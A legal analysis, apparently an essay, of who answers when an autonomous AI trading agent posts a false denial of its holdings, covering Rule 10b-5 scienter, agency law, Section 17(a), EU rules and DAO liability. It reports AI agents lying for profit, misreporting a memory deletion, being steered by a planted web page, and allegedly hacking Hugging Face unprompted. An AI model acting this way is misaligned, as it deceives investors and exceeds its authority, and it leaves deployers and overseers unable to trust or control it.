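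There is a fair argument for including the agent's own data in the sum of what the company knows. The agent bought the shares and wrote the post, so its files may contain both facts, and a company shouldn't be treated as knowing less because it replaced its bookkeeper and marketing assistant with software. But Peterson and Nolette point out in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Software has no intent in that sense, and even if a court pretended that it did, the court might be unable to find out what the intent was.

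Another problem with counting the agent's data as the company's knowledge is that a company whose agent both trades and posts would nearly always "know" that a false statement about its holdings was false, because the trades are on record. If the brokerage's records counted too, this would be true even after a crash had wiped the agent's notes. The result would be close to strict liability (liability without fault), which *Hochfelder* doesn't allow under Rule 10b-5. No court appears to have gone that far, and imputation under agency law raises its own difficulties. A court can more easily use the data as evidence of what people knew. If the system emailed a director the day's holdings and posts every evening, the director probably knew what was in them.

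### Hall's missing defendant and his critics

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, wrote about this gap in "The vanishing defendant", part of a five-part series in Law360 in June and July 2026. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) reports his argument that securities law works only if courts can trace what happened to particular people and judge what they intended and controlled. An agent that makes and carries out its own plans over long periods leaves no obvious human who "decided what, and why".

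In the third article, which Davis Polk also summarises, Hall extends the argument to market manipulation, a doctrine he says "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead". The parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover schemes also require scienter, but an agent might discover that praising a stock and then selling it makes money, and keep doing so, without anyone at the company having decided to manipulate anything. Hall wants Congress to act promptly, and in the final article, quoted by Davis Polk, he contrasts this with the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto".

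In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human telling them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what regulators would do about a similar incident in finance, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

In the ordinary case, the small company is named on the X profile and has the $60,000. Only the guilty mind is missing, so "vanishing defendant" overstates the problem. The phrase fits an anonymous crypto wallet better.

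The first lawsuits over agents may also rely on a more familiar kind of evidence, which is evidence of what people at the company knew. In September a nonprofit sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that the company knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also asserts that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. This is a state-law case about hacking, so it won't decide what Rule 10b-5 requires, but a securities plaintiff could try to prove the company's knowledge in the same way.

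Officials have mostly held that existing law can cope. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argued in a speech that "misconduct remains misconduct," according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. This is right about people who use AI to cheat, the "bad actors" Atkins mentioned, but it doesn't help with a false post that nobody intended.

His predecessor, Gary Gensler, addressed the harder cases in a 2024 speech published on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024). He said that "fraud is fraud", but distinguished harm that somebody programs into a system, harm that its users could have predicted, and harm that nobody could have predicted. He thought most AI deception would be of the first two kinds, and that deploying a model in reckless disregard of foreseeable risks could be fraud. He left the third kind largely to the courts.

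*Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are likely sufficient, even though his company was the victim. But the main US hacking statute also covers mostly intentional conduct, so if no human at OpenAI intended the break-in, prosecutors would face the same gap that Hall describes in securities law.

Manabat argues in *Artificial Insider*, a student note on insider trading by AI, that existing rules deal with much of the problem but don't fully cover an AI system that goes beyond its instructions, and that the SEC has no rule aimed at that risk. The same seems true of false statements. The gap is widest for the first false post by an agent that had given nobody cause for concern. Once a follower complains or the company discovers the falsehood, its managers know that the agent makes false posts. If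 they leave it running unchanged, they will struggle to claim that they didn't expect a second one.

### Looking to the programmer

Singapore's highest court faced a similar gap in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute, not a fraud case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. B2C2's programmer had set the software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it found too few market prices. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its price data. B2C2's software then sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

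B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so four of the five judges asked whether the programmer had realised, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price. They found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed the mistake would have been obvious.

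The majority's method suited deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. A programmer who writes "if prices are missing, ask for 10 bitcoin" has decided in advance what will happen. Nobody wrote code that makes the small company's agent say "I hold none", unless somebody put that sentence in its instructions. The programmer's role is also split between the developer, who trained the model but had never heard of this stock, and the company, which chose the goal but can't interpret the model.

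The period the majority considered is more useful because it runs until the moment of the trade, so what someone learns after setup counts. In the example, knowledge of a false post on Monday would count against the company when the agent posts another on Tuesday. Mance's approach would cover even the first post, since anyone looking at both the post and the brokerage account would see that the post was false. But his approach depends on what a reasonable person would have known, and under *Hochfelder* that isn't enough.

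### Treating unchecked deployment as reckless

American courts could also ask whether the company was reckless to let the agent post at all. CalCorporateLaw suggests asking this about AI that drafts disclosure documents, but there is nothing extreme about using software for a draft that a lawyer then reads. The question better suits an agent that trades a stock and posts about its own position in it, when no person or other software compares the posts with the position.

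A plaintiff has some good arguments that the company was reckless. Checking would have been easy, because the account shows the 40,000 shares at any moment. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), the Second Circuit accepted that failing to check information one has a duty to monitor can be reckless, and that duty probably covers a company's own holdings. By late 2026, widely reported experiments had also shown commercial models lying to suppliers and customers for profit. A company that told its agent only to maximise profit would find it harder than in 2023 to claim that nobody had considered the danger.

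The defence can also cite experiments, since the agents in Zhang and colleagues' simulated trading firm rarely misstated their positions. A risk that small may justify a check, but it is hardly so obvious that the company must have known about it. The defence could add that the company's conduct can't be an extreme departure from ordinary care, because thousands of other customers run agents with the same settings. This argument is weaker, since a whole industry can be careless, but it would probably influence a judge.

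Recklessness can therefore close the gap under existing law, but only for some deployers. It works best against a company that ignored an earlier false post, switched off a safeguard or overrode a warning from the developer, and poorly against a customer who accepted the default settings of a brokerage's ready-made agent.

### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed in 2024 that liability in such cases should not depend on intention. They describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". If the law required intention, people could avoid liability by handing risky work to software. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the software to objective standards, and make the people and organisations that design, deploy and use it responsible for meeting them.

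A court could draw the standard from existing law. It could presume that the actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, given what it knows, or it could apply a duty of reasonable care or strict liability.

The choice of standard changes the result in the example. If the agent had the purchase in its files and denied it anyway, a court would presume that it intended to mislead readers, because they would foreseeably believe there was no conflict of interest. If a crash had erased the record, that presumption would fail, because the statement was correct according to the files the agent still had. The company would still be liable under a reasonable care standard, because a careful speaker would have checked the account.

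The proposal avoids hard questions about machine minds and removes the advantage of not knowing what one's agent is doing. Most of it, though, is incompatible with Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter. Courts often infer that a person intended the obvious result of an act, but they do so to find out what that person was really thinking. Presuming intent where everyone agrees there was none replaces scienter with something else, and a duty of care is a negligence standard. Congress could make that change. Until it does, the proposal fits statutes that already work without scienter.

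### Reading intent from design and logs

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts keep the requirement of human fault but accept three features of an AI system as new evidence for it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The proposal aims to identify the human choices behind the system, without making AI a legal person. A graph of who influenced what would help a court divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

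Suppose the logs show that the agent checked the brokerage account at 10:02, noted that disclosing the shares would weaken demand, and posted "I hold none" at 10:04. This would rule out the lost record and the planted web page as explanations for the false statement. If the design documents also show that the company rewarded the agent only for profit and removed a rule about disclosure, the evidence would begin to implicate people at the company.

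Mukherjee and Chang's framework does not fully establish the state of mind that Rule 10b-5 requires. The logs show what the agent was doing, but not that anyone at the company foresaw it. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the designer was reckless, not just that the agent was badly designed. Mukherjee and Chang test the framework on five cases, including a self-driving car crash and an algorithmic cartel, but none concerns securities fraud.

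The logs may also mislead, because models can invent explanations afterward, as Shkolnikov's tests suggest. A record made before the post deserves more trust than the model's answer to a lawyer's question six months later. A company that expects courts to read its logs also has a reason to keep fewer, unless a rule requires it to keep them.

Even so, this is probably the most usable of the proposals, because a court could adopt it now as a way of weighing evidence. It also makes use of a kind of evidence that human fraudsters seldom leave, since an AI agent may record its reasons for a false statement minutes before making it.

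### Rules that need less than intent

Some US statutes don't require scienter, and the most important for the example is Section 17(a) of the Securities Act. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), a Supreme Court case, two salesmen told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company that was losing money, would start selling a small car within six weeks. The company had no such plans. Its lawyer twice called the salesmen's supervisor, Peter Aaron, to complain, but Aaron did little more than pass the complaint on to one of them. The Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, just as private plaintiffs must, and also under Section 17(a)(1), which covers schemes to defraud. Under the other two parts of Section 17(a), the SEC only has to prove negligence.

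Section 17(a)(2) bans obtaining money or property by means of an untrue statement of material fact or a half-truth. The small company received $260,000 for its 40,000 shares, at a price that the false denial helped to raise. Section 17(a)(3) covers a practice or course of business that operates as a fraud on the purchaser, and the Court read it as concerned with the effect on investors, not the culpability of the person responsible. Running an agent that praises stocks and sells them, without ever checking its posts against its trading account, could be such a practice. Neither provision is limited to the maker of the untrue statement, as Rule 10b-5's ban on false statements is, so the SEC could also avoid the argument over who the maker was.

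Section 17(a) applies only to fraud in the offer or sale of securities. If the agent lied to push the price down so that the company could buy cheaply, the SEC would have to use Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter. The reader of the false statement probably can't sue under Section 17(a). *Aaron* noted that the Court had never decided whether private plaintiffs can, and most appeals courts have since held that they can't. The Justice Department can prosecute violations, but only wilful ones.

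If the deployer is an investment adviser, Section 206(2) of the Advisers Act bans practices that operate as a fraud on clients or prospective clients. Here too the SEC need only show negligence. An advisory firm could violate this provision if its agent falsely told clients that the firm had no interest in a stock, even if nobody at the firm noticed the message. Clients can't sue for damages under Section 206(2). Since a 1979 Supreme Court decision, they can only ask a court to undo the advisory contract and return their fees.

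Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter still, and private investors can enforce it. It covers false statements in a registration statement, the document that a company files before selling securities to the public, but not posts on X. The company is liable even for an innocent error, while its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care. If an agent drafted a registration statement that misreported who owned the company's shares, the company would be liable even if nobody knew of the error. The Court in *Hochfelder* used Section 11 as evidence that Congress says so when it wants investors to be able to sue over negligence.

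For tokens that aren't securities, the CFTC's anti-fraud rule requires intentional or reckless conduct, so the same gap exists. The FTC Act avoids this gap because it treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not anyone meant to. Only the FTC can enforce the Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the agency to win refunds. The agency's usual remedy against a first offender is an order to stop.

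EU law comes closest to a negligence standard. The Market Abuse Regulation treats spreading false or misleading information about a financial instrument as manipulation if the person responsible "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. MiCA uses the same words for crypto-assets. A company ought to know what is in its own brokerage account, so a false "I hold none" meets this test in nearly every version of the example, provided the regulator shows that the statement sent a false signal about the stock.

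National authorities enforce the EU rules. For manipulation under the Market Abuse Regulation, the maximum fine they can impose on a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. Even in the EU, criminal prosecution generally requires intent. Whether investors can claim damages depends on national law.

### The four causes under each standard

The table applies each standard to the small company, assuming that it is the maker of the statement and that the falsehood is material.

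| Why the agent posted "I hold none" | Intent | Recklessness (Rule 10b-5) | Negligence (Section 17(a)(2) and (3), EU rules) | No fault required (FTC Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash wiped out its record of the purchase | No | Only if the company knew that the agent lost records, or the danger was obvious | Probably yes, because nobody made it check the account | Yes |
| It lied to raise its profit | No, unless someone knew and let it continue | Arguable; strong after an earlier false post or a warning | Probably yes | Yes |
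| Someone at the company told it to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It repeated a false web page planted by an outsider | No for the company; yes for the outsider | Unlikely | Probably yes, because the account was a better source than the web | Yes |

The FTC column matters mainly for tokens, because the FTC normally leaves securities to the SEC. In the third row, the person who gave the instruction is assumed to count as the company. Under *Jackson*, even a junior employee would probably count, because that employee supplied the wording of the post.

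The recklessness column applies to the reader who lost $2,000, because only the authorities can use the federal negligence rules that fit this case. State law may offer the reader an easier claim. Under many states' securities statutes, a buyer can recover from a seller who used an untrue statement, unless the seller proves that it didn't know the statement was untrue and couldn't have found out with reasonable care. But these statutes generally require that the defendant sold to the plaintiff, and on an anonymous market the reader would have to show that some of the 1,000 shares came from the company's account.

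## Agency law: when a deployer answers for what its AI agent says

If a human employee of the small company had posted "I hold none" to help sell the 40,000 shares, the company would probably be liable for the lie even if its directors knew nothing of it. Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, makes principals liable for many wrongs they did not personally commit. A reader who finds no guilty mind among the company's staff would therefore want a court to treat the AI agent as an employee.

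Agency law is difficult to apply to AI agents because of how it defines an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an unofficial summary of US case law that courts often follow, requires both sides to consent to the relationship, which software can't do. In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell quotes the Restatement's official comment that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an ...". The comment treats programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them.

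Powell argues that the comment's drafters had in mind simpler software that only followed fixed rules, and that the law should now recognise autonomous systems as persons. No US court appears to have done so.

A court can still hold the company responsible in two ways. It can treat the AI agent's words as the company's own, as it would a letter from the company's printer. Or it can apply the rules for human agents by analogy, even though the AI agent is software.

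### The AI agent's words as the deployer's own

Courts treated a computer's output as its owner's long before language models existed. In 1972 a federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a car policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer does only what people have set it up to do. Nearly every state has since adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, call it well settled that AI agents can form contracts for their users under this statute.

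The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement takes the same approach. After the death of a grandmother in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640 and applied in time. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

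In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada's argument would have failed even for a human representative, since companies are usually liable for what their representatives tell customers.

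Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two C$10 addition errors in the ruling made the damages C$20 too low.

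Lawyers cite *Moffatt* far more often than its rank justifies. The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and the claimant had no lawyer. A few days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The tribunal's conclusion about the website still seems right, and it should also apply to an X account that the small company owns.

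The duty of care doesn't carry over as easily, because the reader who bought at $6.50 was never the company's customer. US courts also tend to limit negligent misrepresentation to information that a business supplies to guide a particular person or a limited group, which usually excludes a post that anyone on X can read. Rule 10b-5 requires more than negligence. Treating the words as the company's own therefore makes the company the maker of the statement, as the ultimate-authority test in *Janus* probably does too, but it doesn't show what anyone at the company knew.

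### Apparent authority and the boiler letter

Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority. The first, actual authority, depends on what the principal has told the agent, and includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who has to send a document overnight for up to $100. That person can choose the courier, but may have to pay the extra $50 if they spend $150 without permission. An AI agent has no money, so its user or some other company would have to pay the $50.

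Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and the principal's own words or conduct led to that belief. Private instructions don't limit it. If X's rules have made the small company name itself on the profile as the account's operator, readers have good reason to think that the account speaks for the company. The American Law Institute states that ending someone's actual authority does not by itself end their apparent authority. So if the company privately told its AI agent to stop discussing stocks but left the labelled account running, readers could still rely on the label.

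The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) explains why this kind of authority suits cases about false statements. The society (ASME) writes safety codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code, which required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 Hydrolevel, whose version had a time delay, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers.

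John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. The reply suggested that time delays were dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets except its lawsuit for salvage value.

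ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the two men's actions or if they had meant to benefit it. The Court rejected both arguments. Requiring approval would encourage ASME to know as little as possible about its people. The men's intentions didn't matter because the letter caused harm through ASME's good name. A person who appears to speak for a principal gives a statement "the weight of the principal's reputation."

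The first of these points applies directly to AI agents. If a company had to answer only for posts it had approved, its safest policy would be not to read or approve any. The point about reputation applies less well, since few readers will have heard of the small company. But readers can see from its name on the profile that a real firm, which knows what it owns, is behind the statement "I hold none".

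An account that doesn't name its deployer is a harder case, because the reader can't have relied on a principal they didn't know existed. Agency law partly addresses this by barring a hidden principal from using private instructions to limit an agent's authority to less than an outsider would reasonably have assumed had they known about the principal. By analogy, an anonymous deployer who told the AI agent not to discuss its holdings couldn't invoke that instruction once identified.

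*Hydrolevel* was an antitrust case, and the Court wanted private antitrust claims to be broad. It has since read private claims under Rule 10b-5 narrowly, and some lawyers have argued that employers should no longer be liable for their employees' securities fraud, because the statute doesn't mention such liability. Most appeals courts have continued to apply agency rules. The *Hydrolevel* opinion itself lists two securities fraud cases among those in which courts had held principals liable based on apparent authority.

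### Imputation and the missing wrongdoer

Under agency law's rule of imputation, a principal is also treated as knowing what its legal agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's work. If one employee both traded and posted for the small company, the company would be treated as knowing what that employee knew about the 40,000 shares.

The main exception is for a legal agent who betrays the principal by acting entirely for their own benefit or someone else's. Even then, courts can often attribute the agent's knowledge to the principal if outsiders relied on the agent in good faith. The chief executive of ChinaCast, an education company, moved about $120 million of its money into outside accounts while telling investors that all was well. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit attributed his guilty state of mind to the company, even though he had been stealing from it, because the investors had relied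 on his apparent authority.

This adverse-interest exception would rarely help the deployer of an AI agent, because software has no interests of its own to put ahead of the company's. The closest case is one where an outsider plants a web page that causes the agent to post a falsehood that helps the outsider. Even then, the reader would have relied on the post in good faith, and the company would still have the $60,000.

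It isn't obvious what an AI agent "knows", though. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes one that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the current session. Lobstar Wilde had the reverse problem after its crash, when its balance was on the blockchain but not in its notes. A court would have to decide whether knowledge means what the AI agent has stored, what is in its session when it writes, or what it could have looked up.

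A more serious difficulty is that all these rules attribute to a company what a person has already done or known. Hardin and James had plotted against Hydrolevel, and ChinaCast's chief executive knew that the money was gone. Since software has no intent of its own, there is no fraud to attribute to the company unless a court first pretends that the AI agent had a guilty mind.

The analogy is therefore more useful for wrongs that require no guilty mind, such as negligent misrepresentation. Under Rule 10b-5, it matters mainly when a person is also involved. If a marketing assistant wrote "say we don't own it" into the AI agent's instructions, that employee had a guilty mind, and the ordinary rules on employees apply without any analogy.

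### When the AI agent breaks its instructions

Suppose the company had told its AI agent never to discuss stocks it owned, but the agent still praised the stock and denied owning it. The company would want to argue that the agent acted on its own.

Employers make the same argument about employees, and it often fails. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, but not for what a nineteenth-century English judge called "a frolic of his own". Under the Restatement, an act falls outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Breaking a rule isn't enough, because a salesman who lies to close a sale is still selling for his employer even if the staff handbook forbids lying. An AI agent that lies so that the company can sell at $6.50 seems to be in the same position.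 The agent's lack of a wage doesn't matter, since even an unpaid volunteer can be an employee under this rule if the principal has the right to control how the work is done.

Cheong and colleagues think the test doesn't work for software. Courts look for signs such as drunkenness or a personal motive to decide whether an employee was acting outside the job, and AI agents show no such signs. One could conclude instead that an AI agent without purposes of its own is always acting within its job. That rule would be simple, but deployers would lose the limit that keeps employers from being liable for everything their employees do.

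Lobstar Wilde's botched gift shows how awkward the test can be to apply. The agent sent a stranger its entire stock of tokens, which served no purpose of its developer, Nik Pash, but it routinely gave small gifts. If a human assistant had misread a balance in the same way, a court would probably call it a mistake at work rather than a frolic.

The alternative is to treat the AI agent as a tool that failed. Under the Restatement's comment on software, when a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument. If a car's brakes fail, for example, the driver is usually liable only if they were careless, and the victim may have a claim against the manufacturer. This could be better for the company than the employee analogy, because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs even when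 they are not at fault themselves.

But a website that shows the wrong price because of a bug has still shown that price. Likewise, whether the post is the company's statement shouldn't depend on instructions that no reader could see. The instructions are relevant to what the company knew and how careful it was, and could count for or against it. A company that banned such posts, tested the ban and checked the account looks innocent. If a company wrote the ban but never checked whether the AI agent obeyed it, the ban is evidence that someone had foreseen the danger.

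The company's position also gets worse once it learns of the false post. Under another of the American Law Institute's rules, a person can be liable for not correcting an outsider's mistaken belief that a transaction is on that person's behalf, if the person knew the belief might lead others to act. The rule covers transactions rather than posts, but a court could reason the same way about a director who reads "I hold none" on Tuesday morning and doesn't correct it.

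Stern and Greenwood point out that although a brokerage's ready-made AI agent can't be the customer's legal agent, the company that provides it can be, if it operates the software on the customer's behalf. The company would then owe the customer loyalty, but the relationship could also harm the customer. If staff at the brokerage knowingly had the AI agent post lies through customers' accounts, someone who read the posts could sue the customer, arguing that the brokerage was speaking for the customer with apparent authority.

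### People who control the company

Under Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who directly or indirectly controls a person or company that violates the Act is liable to the same extent as the violator. Controllers have a defence if they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation.

The provision doesn't make the small company liable as the controller of its AI agent, because the controlled party must be a "person", which under the Act means a human being, a company or a government body. It is more useful against a promoter who has put the X account in the name of a separate company that owns nothing. The empty company may be the only maker of the statement, but the promoter who runs it is a control person. The reader would still have to prove that the empty company itself committed a violation, including scienter. If the promoter ordered the lie, scienter is easy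 enough to prove in principle, because the promoter's state of mind is also treated as the company's. If the AI agent lied unprompted and nobody was reckless, the company committed no violation for which the promoter could share liability.

Courts disagree about how much the plaintiff must prove. The Second Circuit requires the plaintiff to show that the controller culpably took part in the fraud. The Ninth Circuit requires the plaintiff to show only control and a violation, and the controller then has to prove good faith. It set out this approach in *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), a case about a financial adviser who had embezzled his clients' money. To prove good faith, a brokerage had to show that it had a reasonable system of supervision and had enforced it. A promoter who let an AI agent post about a stock without ever comparing the posts with the trading account would struggle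 to show such supervision.

*Hollinger* also held that Section 20(a) adds to employers' ordinary liability and does not replace it. Good faith is no defence to that ordinary liability, so a firm with an excellent compliance department is still liable when an employee commits fraud on the job.

The developer is unlikely to be a control person, because control generally means the power to direct a company's management and policies. A developer that can cut off access to its model has power over only one of the company's tools.

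### How much of agency law to borrow

Few scholars who write about AI agents want courts simply to treat such agents as employees. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't know everything the AI agent does, hasn't said which methods are off limits, and can't be sure whose interests it serves. People who hire human agents have the same problems and deal with them through incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls instead for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

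Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also want to use agency law only by analogy, but are more optimistic about engineering. They treat the law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. For example, an application programming interface (API), through which one piece of software sends requests to another, can limit what an AI agent can do. They criticise Kolt for giving engineers too little to build from and for neglecting third parties. They also warn that treating software as a person could shield companies from liability, and cite Air Canada's defence as an example.

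How an AI agent treats third parties matters most to the reader of a false post. Most research on AI alignment studies whether an AI agent does what its user wants, but an agent that serves the small company perfectly might well lie to the company's buyers. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to disclose whom they act for, as agency law encourages human agents to do. That would help the reader find a defendant, but it wouldn't reveal the 40,000 shares unless developers also trained agents to disclose the principal's interests.

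Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy more thoroughly. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Outsiders can also influence the agent through the text it reads. An AI agent can't reliably carry out a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Cheong and colleagues still accept the idea behind employer liability, that the party best placed to manage a risk should pay for it.

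Much of this criticism concerns the relationship between an AI agent and its user, so it is weaker when a stranger sues the deployer. The agent's loyalty to the small company doesn't matter to someone who read its false statement. The many contributors behind the software make it hard to establish why the model lied, but the company chose to connect that model to a brokerage account and an X account.

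In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks that ordinary tort law can handle AI with a few adjustments. He compares AI to other products, and he compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's mistake to the same problem in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment. Courts found ways to handle that uncertainty. In his economic analysis, AI needs special treatment mainly when the system is very complex or when much of its benefit goes to people other than those who would pay for its mistakes. The small company kept its $60,000 profit, so the second reason doesn't apply to it. The comparison with products is also limited here, because product liability mostly covers injuries and property damage, not trading losses.

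Others would adapt agency law instead of dropping it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents, but that courts and legislators should rework the existing ones. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) goes further and suggests that the law could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and attribute it to people through agency rules, without making the software a legal person. This approach would supply the wrongdoer that the analogy otherwise lacks. Under Rule 10b-5, however, *Hochfelder* would be an obstacle to it, as it is to Ayres and Balkin's proposal.

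### AI agents with no identifiable owner

All these rules require an identifiable deployer. But in crypto, a group of strangers may run an AI agent together, for example by voting with tokens on what it should do. Such a group resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online collective that makes decisions by token vote and often has no registered company behind it. US courts have been willing to let people sue DAOs.

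The founders of the crypto trading platform bZx handed it over to a DAO in 2021. According to the CFTC, one founder had told members that the transfer would protect the business from regulators. In 2022 the CFTC sued the DAO, by then named Ooki DAO, for offering illegal leveraged trading. The agency had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this and treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued under its common name. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

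That judgment was against the group, not its members. Other cases have gone further. Hackers stole about $55 million from bZx, and users who lost money sued the people behind it. In 2023, another federal judge in California let the users argue that the holders of bZx's voting tokens were partners. Each partner in a general partnership is personally liable for its debts, and people can form one without meaning to by running a business together for profit.

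In the Lido DAO case, a court applied the same idea to large investors. Lido lets people earn a return on their ether. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens that gave holders a vote in its affairs, and he claimed the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria let Samuels proceed with claims that Lido was a general partnership and that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners in it. The judge dismissed a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged enough about its part in running Lido. Both partnership rulings came early in the cases, before the plaintiffs had to prove anything.

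On this reasoning, people who vote on an AI agent's instructions and share its profits could be personally liable for its false posts. Someone who only buys a token named after the agent probably isn't a partner. Holders of LOBSTAR, for instance, could hope that its price would rise, but buying it gave them no say in what Lobstar Wilde did. Groups can protect their members by registering as limited liability companies, which Wyoming has allowed DAOs to do since 2021.

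Partnership law is less useful when one anonymous person launches an AI agent, gives it a wallet and disappears. That person is still liable in principle, because the AI agent was their instrument when they set it running. They might reply that they no longer own or control it, but a person can be responsible for starting something they can no longer stop. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did hold that the government could not sanction certain unchangeable programs of the crypto service Tornado Cash as property, because nobody could own them. But that ruling was about property, not about who is responsible for launching a program.

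Someone could also deliberately set up a company for an AI agent to run. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to use flexible state company laws to create a limited liability company that has no members and is run by software. The reader could sue that company and might win, but could collect only what the company owned, which might be nothing if the AI agent had already moved its trading profits to another wallet. Powell notes that state legislatures could easily amend their laws to prevent such companies.

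## What regulators have charged algorithmic traders and robo-advisers with

In cases over trading software, robo-advisers and exaggerated claims about AI, regulators have always charged a firm or a human being. A company with no members, run by software, would be a new kind of defendant. Most of the firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the facts below are largely the regulators' version.

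### Trading software

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost control of its order router. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to one of eight servers. Knight was installing new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server, and nobody checked his work.

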